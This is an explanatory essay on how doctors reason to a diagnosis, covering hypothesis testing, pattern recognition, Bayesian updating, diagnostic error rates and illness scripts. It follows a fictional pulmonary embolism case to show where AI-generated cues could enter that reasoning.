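# How doctors reason to a diagnosis, and where AI-generated cues can change it

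## How a diagnosis is reached: the basic terms and one patient

Clinical reasoning is the thinking a doctor does to work out what is wrong with a patient and decide what to do about it. Its first half, diagnostic reasoning, ends when the doctor can name a disease that explains the symptoms well enough to act on. Two models dominate the study of how doctors reach a diagnosis. In the hypothetico-deductive model, they form a few guesses early in the visit and then gather information to test them. In the pattern-recognition model, they match the patient to cases and descriptions of disease they remember. The difference matters more in practice now that artificial intelligence (AI) programs can suggest diagnoses, score risks or propose treatments while the doctor is still deciding. These suggestions may affect a doctor who is testing guesses differently from one who has already recognised a pattern.

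### One visit, from complaint to plan

A 54-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with two days of breathlessness and a sharp pain on the right side of her chest when she breathes in. She has a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C. Her heart rate is 108 beats a minute, and her blood oxygen level is slightly low.

Two diseases could explain this. A chest infection such as pneumonia is common, and antibiotics usually cure it. A pulmonary embolism is a clot, typically from a vein in the leg, that has lodged in an artery of the lung. It is less common but can kill quickly, and doctors treat it with an anticoagulant, a drug that stops the clot from growing. Both diseases can cause breathlessness, pain on breathing in, a fast pulse and a mild fever.

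Each fact about her is a cue, a piece of information that can shift a doctor's thinking about a patient. The cough and the temperature suggest infection, while the pulse fits either disease. The doctor will find other cues only by looking for them. When the doctor asks about travel, she mentions a nine-hour coach journey the week before. When the doctor asks about her legs, she remembers that her left calf has been sore since the journey, which few people with chest symptoms would mention unprompted.

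A hypothesis is a diagnosis the doctor is considering to explain the findings, and the differential diagnosis is the list of hypotheses still under consideration. In the textbook chapter *Clinical Reasoning*, McDonough tells medical students to include both the most likely and the most serious possibilities on that list. Pulmonary embolism can therefore be near the top even when the doctor thinks infection is more likely. McDonough adds that an experienced doctor usually has a differential diagnosis in mind by the end of the patient's account.

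The chest X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. It looks like infection, although lung tissue that a clot has starved of blood can cast a similar shadow. The doctor settles on chest infection and gives a first dose of antibiotics. Chest infection is now the working diagnosis, the hypothesis the doctor is acting on but may still drop. Meanwhile, a blood test shows a high level of D-dimer, a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down clots. Infection can raise D-dimer too, so the embolism remains possible but unproven.

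The doctor must now choose among plans. The patient could go home with antibiotics and come back in two days. She could have a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries of the lung but involves some radiation and an injection of contrast dye. Or she could start an anticoagulant at once and have the scan afterwards, which protects her if there is a clot but exposes her to a risk of bleeding if there is none. Judging and comparing such options is called plan evaluation. It overlaps with diagnosis because doctors often treat partly to learn what is wrong. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) quotes an intensive-care clinician as saying, "Response to treatment is diagnostic information". In this case the doctor orders the scan first. It shows a clot in an artery of the right lung, and the working diagnosis changes.

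The woman is fictional, but *Pulmonary thromboembolism*, a case report, describes the same confusion in a real patient. A 63-year-old woman had a fever and chest pain and was coughing up blood, which led her physician to suspect a lung infection. She had also been sitting for long periods, both her legs were swollen and her D-dimer was high, but the physician put these signs down to her age and a general tendency to clot. The hospital lacked the equipment for CT angiography.

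When researchers use a written patient case like this one in an experiment, they call it a vignette. Every doctor meets the same patient, so differences in their answers come from the doctors or from whatever help the experimenters gave them. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians to think aloud over the same four intensive-care cases, drawn from real records and presented with short vignettes and different AI displays. The drawback of vignettes is that doctors cannot examine the patient or see how the patient does afterward. The physicians in that study pointed out that a real decision would include not only the choice of treatment but also when and how to check the response.

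### Two accounts of the same visit

In the hypothetico-deductive model, the doctor forms a few hypotheses within minutes of hearing about the breathlessness and the pain, then uses them to guide the rest of the visit. The question about travel tests these hypotheses, because a long journey makes a clot more likely but does little to support infection. The D-dimer and the scan also test them. The model comes from studies by Arthur Elstein and colleagues, and Sivaraman and colleagues observe that medical teachers often treat it as an ideal for reasoning. If doctors think this way, the woman is in danger when the doctor never considers embolism or collects only the evidence that bears on infection.

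In the pattern-recognition model, a doctor sees a woman with a fever, a cough and pain on breathing in, and thinks of pneumonia much as one recognises a face, without listing alternatives and testing them. She may resemble an earlier patient or fit an illness script, a remembered description of who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body and what signs and symptoms result. A colleague who has seen several embolisms mistaken for pneumonia might think of a clot instead. Doctors can therefore be misled by which cases and scripts they remember, and by a patient's close resemblance to the wrong one. McDonough advises checking such a first impression to make sure that everything fits and to rule out more dangerous causes.

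An observer would struggle to tell which process a doctor was using. Either doctor might ask about the calf, one to test a guess and the other because the case already looked like a clot. A doctor could also use both processes in one visit. Sivaraman and colleagues assign pattern recognition to the first impression and hypothesis testing to the later rounds of revising it.

### Where an AI-generated cue could enter

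An AI-generated cue is one that an algorithm produces, such as a suggested diagnosis, a risk score, a flagged oddity or a proposed plan. Sivaraman and colleagues define such cues as discrete pieces of AI information, each able to influence a decision on its own. They contrast this with the usual model in research on AI advice, in which a program recommends an answer and the user accepts or ignores it. Their definition also covers cues that contain no answer, such as a note that the woman's heart rate is high for a patient with a mild fever.

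Medicine has long relied on machines for information. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, argues that AI changes the kind of information doctors receive. A laboratory analyser supplies a D-dimer level, and the doctor decides what it means. An AI system can also supply the interpretation, such as "pulmonary embolism, 30%", and that conclusion enters the doctor's reasoning directly.

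In the woman's visit such a cue could arrive at four points:

1. Before the first impression. A nurse has entered her age, complaint and vital signs, and when the doctor opens the record a list of likely diagnoses is already there, with pneumonia first and embolism third.
2. During questioning and testing. The doctor has some hypotheses and is choosing what to ask next, and the program prompts for recent travel and leg pain.
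3. After a working diagnosis. The doctor has entered "chest infection", and the program replies that the pulse and the oxygen level would also fit an embolism.
4. While the doctor weighs plans. The program displays an estimated risk of sending her home without a scan, or the share of doctors who scanned similar patients.

The words "pulmonary embolism" could appear on the screen at any of these moments. At the first moment, they would be among the earliest things the doctor learned about the patient, but by the third they would contradict a judgement the doctor had already made and begun to act on.

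### How common and how harmful diagnostic error is

The case for adding such cues rests on how many diagnoses go wrong. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimates that errors in US outpatient care affect about 12 million adults a year, or 5.08%, which is the figure usually cited. It counts as an error any missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available at the time. Most of the estimate comes from one study of 81,483 primary-care patients in two health systems. A program searched their records for visits followed by events that suggested an error, and reviewers then read a sample of charts from both flagged and unflagged visits.

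| What followed the visit | Visits | Charts reviewed | Errors found | Errors projected to all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital admission within 14 days | 1,086 | 674 | 141 (20.9%) | 227 |
| Unscheduled return visit within 14 days | 14,777 | 669 | 36 (5.4%) | 795 |
| Neither | 193,810 | 614 | 13 (2.1%) | 4,104 |

The projected errors add up to 5,126, or 6.29% of the patients. About 80.5% of American adults seek outpatient care in a year, so the rate among all adults is 5.06%. Two separate studies, one of missed bowel cancer and one of missed lung cancer, add 0.02 points, for a total of 5.08%. Four fifths of the projected errors are extrapolated from the thirteen charts in the bottom row, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. Singh and colleagues thought the true rate could be well above 5%, since a reviewer cannot find an error that left no trace in the chart.

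They also estimated that about half of these errors could have caused severe harm, and stated that this did not mean half the patients were harmed. Some later writers have missed this distinction. For example, *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* describes nearly half of the 12 million errors as "causing serious harm".

Other studies have also found rates of roughly one in twenty, though the studies count different things. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of general practitioners reviewed 2,057 consultations in 21 English practices and agreed that a diagnostic opportunity was possibly, likely or certainly missed in 4.3% of them. They rated the avoidable harm as moderate to severe in 37% of those cases. Hospital figures are higher. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of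 diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%.

In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) give the leading estimate of serious harm, that 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year after a misdiagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. They calculated this disease by disease rather than by following patients. They took the number of new cases of 15 dangerous diseases from hospital and cancer records, multiplied it by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and multiplied again by the share of those errors that end in death or serious disability. Adding other vascular events, infections and cancers brought the total to 603,000 serious harms a year. They then divided by 0.758 to cover all diseases, because earlier clinical studies had attributed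 75.8% of serious harms to these three categories.

Both of the woman's candidate diagnoses are among the 15. Doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 20.4% of cases of venous thromboembolism, which includes pulmonary embolism, compared with 9.5% for pneumonia. Pneumonia still accounts for more cases of serious harm, about 68,000 a year compared with 35,000, because it is more than four times as common. For heart attack, another cause of chest pain, the miss rate is only 1.5%. In *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, Newman-Toker (2025) credits that low rate to new tests, chest-pain protocols and quality measures with financial incentives, and takes it as evidence that misses are preventable.

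The weakest step in the calculation is estimating how often errors lead to serious harm. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, traced this estimate to five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors, a rate of 30.8% that the calculation then adjusts for each disease. Two of the five were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to remember the most harmful ones. Two others selected charts using warning signs that are more likely to appear when a patient has been harmed. The critics also objected to counting secondary diagnoses equally with the main reason for admission. Excluding secondary diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000, which they thought was closer to the truth, and they preferred to write that errors "contributed to" the harm. Newman-Toker has since raised the estimate to about 909,000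 by applying the same method to more recent visit numbers. Half a million is the safer figure to use, and it still makes an equally strong case for improving diagnosis.

None of these totals includes the opposite mistake, treating people for diseases they do not have, and that omission matters for pulmonary embolism. *Time to diagnostic certainty for saddle pulmonary embolism in hospitalized patients* cites a survey of physician-reported errors in which embolism was the most common misdiagnosis, and in nearly half of those cases the doctor had considered it late or not at all. The paper also describes overdiagnosis as common, since scans pick up small clots that may be better left untreated. A program that suggested embolism for every breathless patient would reduce missed cases but send many people with pneumonia for scans. Newman-Toker and colleagues do not count that trade-off as an improvement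 in diagnosis.

A useful cue therefore has to reach the right doctor about the right patient while it can still make a difference. Which of the four points it helps at may depend on which model of reasoning is true. If doctors work by testing hypotheses, a cue before or during questioning could add the embolism to the list while there is still time to ask about the calf. If they work by recognition, the same early cue might replace the doctor's own first impression, and a later one would have to overcome an impression of pneumonia that already seems complete.

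## Hypothetico-deductive reasoning: early guesses and their testing

In the early 1970s, American medical schools taught students to diagnose in a fixed sequence: take a complete history, examine the whole patient, sometimes run routine tests, and only then work out what the findings meant. In a 1973 dissertation, *Heuristic Training for Diagnostic Problem Solving Among Advanced Medical Students*, Gordon calls this the stepwise approach. Teachers insisted on it because a student who guessed too soon might look only for facts that fit the guess. But researchers who watched practising doctors found that nearly all of them, including professors who taught the stepwise approach, made early guesses and tested them.

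### The Michigan studies

Many of these observations came from a project at Michigan State University directed by Arthur Elstein and Lee Shulman. Elstein, Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the results in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), which is still the standard reference for the hypothetico-deductive model. The team studied experienced physicians, including some whom colleagues considered excellent diagnosticians. Each physician saw simulated patients, people trained to act out a case, in a setting much like an ordinary visit. The physicians thought aloud as they worked. The researchers also played back videotapes of the visits and asked the physicians what they had been thinking at each point.

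The physicians had three to five hypotheses in mind within seconds or minutes, according to a University of Oxford (2013) talk about the study. For *Training of Medical Students in a Problem-Solving Skill* (1973), Linda Allal, a doctoral student on the project, showed eight experienced physicians films of the first four to six minutes of a visit, shot from the doctor's point of view. She counted anything from "psychological problem" to "myocardial infarction" as a hypothesis. Some of the physicians' hypotheses were specific diseases that came under broader headings, and some were competing explanations for the same findings. For the woman with breathlessness, "infection" might cover pneumonia and bronchitis, with pulmonary embolism as an alternative to both.

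Elstein and his colleagues divided the work into four stages, all of which occur in the woman's visit:

1. The doctor notices cues. She is breathless, it hurts when she breathes in, and her pulse is 108.
2. The doctor generates hypotheses. Pneumonia comes to mind, then embolism.
3. The doctor interprets the cues in the light of each hypothesis. The cough favours pneumonia, the coach journey favours embolism, and the pulse fits both.
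4. The doctor evaluates the hypotheses by weighing the cues together and deciding whether one diagnosis is likely enough to act on.

If testing supports none of the early hypotheses, the doctor looks for more cues or thinks of new hypotheses, and tests again. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, describe this process as a guided search in which the doctor works out what else should be present if a hypothesis is true, then looks for it. They also point out that thoroughness in collecting findings is separate from accuracy in interpreting them, so a doctor can collect every finding and still misread several.

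### Why a clinical test seldom refutes a diagnosis

The model takes its name from the philosophy of science. In the philosophical version, a scientist proposes a hypothesis, deduces what must happen if it is true, and checks whether it does. A failed prediction refutes the hypothesis, but a successful one does not prove it. Barrows and Tamblyn (1980), in *Problem-Based Learning*, considered clinical reasoning very similar, if not identical, to this process and called it the "scientific method" of clinical medicine. Howard Barrows was a neurologist at McMaster University in Canada, where a second group was studying how doctors reason.

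The comparison fails because few diseases produce the same finding in every patient. Many people with a clot in the lung have no calf pain, so a painless calf would have made an embolism less likely in the woman without excluding it. An embolism would explain her high D-dimer, but so would pneumonia. Most clinical findings likewise change only how probable a diagnosis is. When doctors say they have ruled out a disease, they usually mean it has become too unlikely to justify more tests.

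### How far a test should change the doctor's mind

Bayes's theorem, a rule of probability, gives the size of the change. It needs two quantities. One is the prior probability, the chance of the disease before the test result is known. The other is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence: how common the result is among people with the disease, divided by how common it is among people without it. The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

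posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 15% of women with this complaint and these vital signs have an embolism, and that a test is positive in 91% of patients with an embolism and 11.4% of patients without one. (These figures are invented.) The prior odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 91 ÷ 11.4, or about 8, so a positive result raises the odds to 1.41, a probability of 59%. A negative result occurs in 9% of patients with an embolism and 88.6% of those without one, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.1, and it lowers the probability from 15% to about 2%.

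The same calculation for 1,000 such women gives these numbers:

| Test result | With a clot | Without a clot | Total | Share with a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 137 | 97 | 234 | 59% |
| Negative | 13 | 753 | 766 | 2% |
| All women | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 15% |

About four in ten of the women who test positive have no clot, even though the test is fairly good, because women without a clot far outnumbered women with one. Elstein and Schwarz describe a common mistake in which doctors judge the probability of a disease by how closely the patient resembles the typical case and forget how common the disease is.

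Weak evidence changes the probability much less. Her high D-dimer might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise her probability from 15% to 21%. A doctor can multiply the ratios of several findings only if the findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it. A sore calf and a swollen calf often come from the same clot in the leg, so counting both fully overstates the evidence.

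Elstein and Schwarz thought that probably only a minority of doctors used Bayes's theorem in daily practice. *Transforming clinical reasoning* (2026) likewise describes doctors as revising their hypotheses by rules of thumb, without calculating probabilities. The theorem is therefore a standard for judging doctors' reasoning rather than a description of it. By that standard, doctors who receive findings one at a time tend to change their minds too little.

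### A diagnosis that is not on the list

If the prior odds are zero, no test result can raise them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A doctor who never thinks of embolism is in much the same position. The doctor attributes the sore calf to a pulled muscle and the low oxygen to pneumonia, and sees no reason to order the scan. Even a very careful comparison of pneumonia with bronchitis will only show which of the two wrong diagnoses fits better.

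The comparison with a zero prior is inexact, because a doctor can think of a new hypothesis at any time, or order a scan for one disease and find another. Elstein and Schwarz advise doctors to reconsider the whole problem as findings come in, because in many complex cases the first hypotheses do not include the right diagnosis. They warn that this is harder if the doctor has already committed to one hypothesis. Early support, in which doctors see suggestions before they begin testing, could supply the missing diagnosis.

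Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues, in *LCS*, designed heart cases to show how much a diagnosis depends on which diseases the reader considers. They asked four medical students, four trainees and four specialists in children's heart disease to think aloud while reading files from real patients. In one file, the heart sounds were typical of atrial septal defect, a common hole between the upper chambers of the heart. The patient had a different defect, in which the veins from the lungs connect to the wrong place. This defect can produce the same sounds, but other findings in the file did not fit atrial septal defect. A reader who knew only the common disease could notice the mismatch and still have no better hypothesis.

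### From a probability to a treatment

Knowing that the chance of a clot is 59% does not by itself tell the doctor whether to start an anticoagulant. That also depends on how much the drug would help if there is a clot and how much it would hurt if there is none. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a rule that combines the two. Call the chance of disease p. On average, treatment brings a gain of p × benefit and a loss of (1 − p) × harm, where benefit is the net gain to a patient who has the disease and harm is the net loss to one who does not. The gain and the loss are equal at the treatment threshold:

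threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Suppose an anticoagulant does nine times as much good to a woman with a clot as it does harm, through bleeding, to a woman without one. The threshold for treatment is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The woman's 15% chance of a clot is above that, so the doctor has reason to treat her while waiting for the test. A positive result would confirm that choice, and a negative one would lower the chance to 2%, which would be a reason to stop. If she had just had an operation, bleeding would be more dangerous. If that tripled the harm, the threshold would rise to 25%, and the doctor should wait for the result before treating.

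The threshold also helps a doctor decide whether a test is worth doing. If a negative result had a likelihood ratio of 0.8, it would lower the patient's chance of a clot from 15% to 12%. That is still above the 10% threshold, so the doctor would treat her whatever the result.

Doctors often mix their estimate of a disease's probability with their judgement of the benefit of treating it, which Pauker and Kassirer's rule keeps separate. Elstein and Schwarz report that doctors tend to overestimate the probability of serious but treatable diseases because they would hate to miss one. The rule already includes that worry in the benefit of treatment, which lowers the probability needed to justify treating, so a doctor who also raises the probability estimate counts the worry twice.

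### Do doctors guess early, and do the guesses guide their questions?

The Michigan physicians might have been unusual, since the project had picked some of them for their reputation. Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) therefore chose 18 family physicians and 19 general internists at random for *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*. They studied 62 visits with simulated patients in the doctors' normal practice setting, then reviewed the recordings and transcripts with the doctors. These doctors also formed several hypotheses early, and the pattern changed little between the study's four patient problems.

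The timing of the guesses is well established, but there is less agreement about what kind of thinking produces them. In 1985, Christine McGuire doubted that labels that "pop" into a doctor's head within moments of meeting a patient are genuine hypotheses. She thought this looked more like matching the patient to a pattern (quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of this research by Servant-Miklos, 2018). Allal's results from the Michigan project support her, as Allal concluded that the physicians' first ideas came mainly from direct association with the cues, and much less from a planned search. If so, the hypothetico-deductive model describes how doctors test a guess better than it describes how they arrive at one.

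There is also good evidence that doctors' early guesses guide their questions. Barrows and colleagues found that doctors asked about the problem in front of them rather than working through a routine inquiry meant to collect everything. According to Gordon, doctors still asked routine questions when they had run out of hypotheses, when they wanted time to think, or when they had reached a diagnosis and wanted to make sure they had missed nothing.

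Some of this evidence depends on the doctors' own explanations, which may be unreliable. A doctor who watches a recording of herself asking about the calf can easily give a reason she did not have at the time. But the researchers observed directly that the doctors skipped the routine inquiry.

### Why testing hypotheses does not explain expertise

The early researchers hoped to find a general skill that made some doctors better diagnosticians, so that medical schools could teach it. If testing hypotheses were that skill, experts should do it differently from beginners. The McMaster group looked for such a difference in *Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (Neufeld, Norman and colleagues, 1981). They compared randomly chosen students from three classes with a group of doctors. They also followed another 22 students, testing them yearly from before their clinical training to the first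 year after graduation. All participants examined a simulated patient and then explained their thinking while watching the recording.

More advanced students made better diagnoses and better treatment decisions, but most measures of how they reasoned stayed the same. The only measure of reasoning associated with both education and better results was a score for the content of the hypotheses. In *Research in clinical reasoning*, Norman (2005) writes that experts in these studies had "not more, not quicker, but better hypotheses" than novices. Feltovich and colleagues report that, in the Michigan group's work, more expert physicians interpreted findings more accurately in relation to the hypotheses they were considering than less expert physicians did. Both differences concern what doctors know about diseases.

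A second result was just as damaging to the idea of a general skill. If such a skill existed, a doctor who did well on a chest case should usually do well on an abdominal one. Norman reports that the correlation between success on one case and on another was typically only 0.1 to 0.3, and even at 0.3, performance on one case accounts for only 9% of the variation on the other. Elstein named this content specificity. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reports that later studies found it even between cases in the same specialty.

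Low correlations may also arise because a single case is a crude measure of ability. Gordon found that several cases would be needed to score a student's diagnostic accuracy reliably, so content specificity may look stronger than it is. Crude measurement is a weaker explanation for the McMaster results, in which students' diagnoses improved with education but most aspects of their reasoning did not change.

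Two training experiments from the Michigan project also suggest that content matters more than procedure. Gordon taught 16 of 32 advanced students five general rules for testing hypotheses, such as keeping at least two or three competing hypotheses in mind and reviewing earlier findings whenever a new hypothesis appeared. The other 16 used their own rules. The trained students were somewhat more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they did no better on cost or the other measures. With only 16 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

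Allal's training was more successful. She had 32 second-year students watch the opening minutes of filmed visits, write down their hypotheses, and then read which hypotheses experienced physicians had formed and which cues had prompted them. On a later test, these students generated better hypotheses than 16 untrained students. They had practised the strategy but had also learned which diseases an experienced doctor would consider for particular patients. Allal scored the students' hypotheses against those of experienced physicians, so her experiment does not show whether the training led to more correct diagnoses.

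By 2002 Elstein himself, writing with Schwarz, accepted that good and poor diagnosticians both test hypotheses, and that accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of the subject. They gave up the claim that skill in generating and testing hypotheses explains expertise, but they still thought that difficult cases require doctors to do this systematically. Servant-Miklos therefore goes too far in reading their position as an admission that the theory was largely wrong.

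McMaster, which had been the medical school best known for the problem-solving approach, had by then changed its teaching. Between 1977 and 1984 it had introduced a curriculum built around solving patients' problems, with much less basic science. According to Servant-Miklos, it replaced that curriculum in 1993 after many students failed the national medical examination. One school's examination results are weak evidence about how doctors think, especially since Barrows and Tamblyn had argued that such examinations mostly test memory for isolated facts.

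### Unfamiliar cases and beginners

The strongest argument for the model today is that doctors need to reason this way when they do not recognise what they see. In familiar cases, experts often reason forward, straight from the findings to a diagnosis. Elstein and Schwarz suggest that doctors switch to testing hypotheses when a case seems difficult, and that the perceived difficulty depends on the doctor's knowledge and experience. The woman's visit might be easy for a lung specialist and hard for a doctor in their first week of emergency work. Direct evidence for this division is limited. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (2026) claims only "some empirical evidence" that some clinicians reason this way in complex cases.

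Norman cites a study that seems to count against the model. In it, experts and novices both used several methods, and hypothesis testing was less strongly associated with correct diagnoses than pattern recognition was. This doesn't show that hypothesis testing is the worse method, because doctors may turn to it mainly when they fail to recognise a disease, and so use it most on the cases they are most likely to get wrong.

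The same argument supports teaching this method to students, since almost any case is difficult for a beginner. A University of Washington textbook tells students to look for findings that support or count against each illness on their list, and to expect most of their reasoning to be slow and deliberate until they know more. In the preface to *Problem-Based Learning*, Barrows recalls that without such a method, some students collected facts by ritual and tried to add them up afterwards, while others settled on a diagnosis from a single symptom and never considered an alternative.

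Gordon's rule about competing hypotheses is a sensible remedy for the second habit, although his experiment could not show that it worked. Its value depends on what the student knows. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History*, a guide for student clinicians, likewise states that the whole method achieves little without accurate and well-organised medical knowledge. A student who suspects pneumonia in the woman with breathlessness can follow the rule and look for a competing diagnosis, but will think of embolism only after learning that a clot in the lung can cause a fever and a shadow on the X-ray.

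## Pattern recognition: remembered cases, prototypes and illness scripts

A student who has learned that a clot in the lung can cause a fever still has to think of a clot when a breathless patient arrives. *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996) cites a study of randomly chosen physicians by Barrows and colleagues. In that study, doctors almost always settled on the right diagnosis if it was among their first hypotheses, but missed it about six times out of seven if it was not.

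Pattern recognition is the usual explanation for how a diagnosis comes to mind quickly. The term covers three claims about what doctors keep in memory. They may remember individual patients, an average patient for each disease, or a structured account of how each disease arises and presents.

### Three claims about memory

In exemplar theory, a doctor remembers individual cases, or exemplars, and a new patient brings to mind the most similar one and its diagnosis. Norman compares this to everyday categories such as "dog", which people form partly from the many particular dogs they have met. Eva (2004) demonstrates the process on the reader in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*. The article opens with a 43-year-old woman who has sudden breathlessness, fever and chest pain on breathing in. When the same case appears again a little later, even a reader with no medical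 training can suggest pneumonia or a clot in the lung, because they have seen the case before.

According to prototype theory, a doctor remembers an average case of each disease and chooses the disease whose average the new patient most resembles. The prototype of pneumonia has a cough, a fever and a shadow on the X-ray, even if no single patient had all three.

An average loses information about which findings occur together. Suppose a doctor has seen four patients with embolisms, two with a swollen calf and no fever and two with a fever and no swollen calf. In the average case, each sign is half present. A new patient with a fever and a normal calf exactly matches two of the four patients, but is no closer to the average than someone with neither sign.

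An illness script adds order and cause. The three theories give different accounts of what might happen when the woman arrives:

| What the doctor remembers | What she brings to mind | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | A patient from last winter with the same sharp pain, who had pneumonia | The resemblance may have nothing to do with the disease |
| An average for each disease | Typical pneumonia, with a cough, a fever and a shadow on the X-ray | An unusual embolism can look more like the average pneumonia |
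| Illness scripts | A long journey, then a clot in the leg, then breathlessness | A doctor who has not heard about the journey may never think of the script |

A researcher can separate the first two theories by using two equally typical patients with the same disease, only one of whom resembles somebody the doctor has already seen. The resemblance should help if doctors rely on remembered cases, but make no difference if they rely on averages. The researcher can separate scripts from averages by changing the order of the findings, because a plain average has no order.

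The theories are also compatible. In *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise*, Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990) introduced a theory of expertise based on illness scripts, in which a script can describe "prototypical or even actual patients".

### What one earlier patient can do

*Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) made the first of these comparisons. In three experiments, general practitioners and residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed skin disorders after seeing other cases in the same setting. They did better on a new case if it resembled one they had seen. An earlier case of the same disease that looked different helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having the disease in mind. The correct diagnosis was always among the printed choices, so doctors could not fail on the dissimilar cases merely because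 they could not recall the disease's name.

The effect still appeared when the test came two weeks after the first case. It also appeared both when doctors gave a quick first impression and when they had to argue for several diagnoses before choosing. Brooks and colleagues therefore showed that individual cases influence diagnosis in a way that averages of past cases cannot explain, although doctors may well remember averages too.

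Norman reports that in later experiments with skin cases, accuracy rose by about 40% among residents and 28% to 44% among students when a case resembled an earlier one. Norman and Brooks estimate that resemblance to a specific case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology. But skin diseases are unusually visual, so the effect might have been limited to pictures.

Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, used patient descriptions to make new cases resemble earlier ones. They taught 41 medical students and 27 family-medicine residents with electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, each accompanied by a short description of a patient. In an example Norman gives, half the residents saw a heart attack tracing described as a 55-year-old banker's, while the other half saw one described as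 an 80-year-old woman's. In the test, everyone saw a new tracing from a 55-year-old banker. The correct answer was left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, but the researchers had chosen tracings that could be read as either condition.

Residents who had come across a similar description were right 23% of the time, compared with 46% for those who had not. Working in a bank does not indicate which of the two conditions a person has, and a resident who thought about it would surely have agreed. The students were equally accurate whether or not they had come across a similar description, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the residents' mistakes.

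This is the best evidence for a common objection to pattern recognition, that an irrelevant resemblance can mislead. But Hatala and colleagues deliberately used ambiguous tracings and arranged for the resemblance to point to the wrong answer. In ordinary practice, a patient's age and occupation often do bear on the diagnosis, so letting them bring earlier patients to mind often helps the doctor.

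But experts seem to make such mistakes outside experiments designed to mislead them. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts still made a significant share of their errors on skin slides that residents found fairly easy. According to Norman and Brooks, typical slides accounted for about 40% of the errors made by residents, general practitioners and dermatologists alike. Confusion with an earlier patient explains these errors better than the idea that expertise means mastering ever more complex rules, since errors on textbook examples should then be the first to disappear.

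Teaching the rules doesn't remove the effect either. In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) found that when people learned rules for diagnosing skin disease, the particular examples used in teaching substantially affected their later accuracy. In *Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis*, Dore, Brooks and colleagues discuss evidence that even a single feature can influence a diagnosis if it looks the way it did in an earlier case. A doctor might think of pneumonia because the shadow on the woman's X-ray has the same shape as one from last week.

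### How an illness script works

The idea of a script comes from psychology, and the standard example is a visit to a restaurant. Custers (2015), in *Thirty years of illness scripts*, explains that anyone who knows the restaurant script expects to exchange money for food and can fill in details nobody mentions, such as a menu. The script has slots, each with a default value that people assume until they learn otherwise. Most diseases can also be described as a sequence of events.

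In 1984 Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows divided the illness script into three parts. For pulmonary embolism they might contain the following:

- Enabling conditions, which make the disease more likely: a long journey, a recent operation, an earlier clot.
- The fault, which is what goes wrong in the body: a clot forms in a leg vein, breaks loose and blocks an artery in the lung.
- Consequences, which are the complaints and signs: breathlessness, pain on breathing in, a fast pulse and sometimes a fever.

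A script is useful only if the patient's story brings it to mind. *Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning* (Bowen, 2006) describes a hypothetical case in which two residents see the same man with a painful knee. The less experienced resident reports that the pain started last night and suggests infection, rheumatoid arthritis or Lyme disease. The other notices that the man has had repeated attacks, each sudden, severe and confined to one joint, with no pain in between, and recognises gout. Bowen argues that turning "last night" into "acute" and "I've had problems like this before" into "recurrent" helps the doctor find the right script, because doctors store their knowledge of disease in those terms.

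Schmidt and colleagues thought that experienced doctors' scripts contain a great deal about the circumstances and consequences of illness but little about the underlying fault in the body. A student may work out that a blocked artery keeps blood from reaching part of the lung, which lowers the oxygen level and makes the patient breathe faster. An experienced doctor can go straight from a long journey and breathlessness to embolism. Experienced doctors keep their knowledge of mechanisms, though. Norman reports that expert kidney specialists used far more of it than novices on very difficult kidney cases, and were much more successful.

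### Testing the script theory

A doctor who has a script in mind should take in information more quickly when it fits the script. Custers and colleagues tested this in 1996 with 30 sixth-year medical students and 30 Dutch family doctors with an average of almost 12 years' experience. The experimenter named a disease, and a computer then presented a patient one statement at a time, starting with the patient's background. Participants pressed a button to see each new statement and finally judged whether the patient had the disease. The researchers varied whether the background and the symptoms were typical of the disease.

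| Background and symptoms | Students (milliseconds per word) | Family doctors (milliseconds per word) |
|---|---|---|
| Both typical | 230 | 190 |
| Only the symptoms typical | 240 | 221 |
| Only the background typical | 253 | 224 |
| Neither typical | 268 | 232 |

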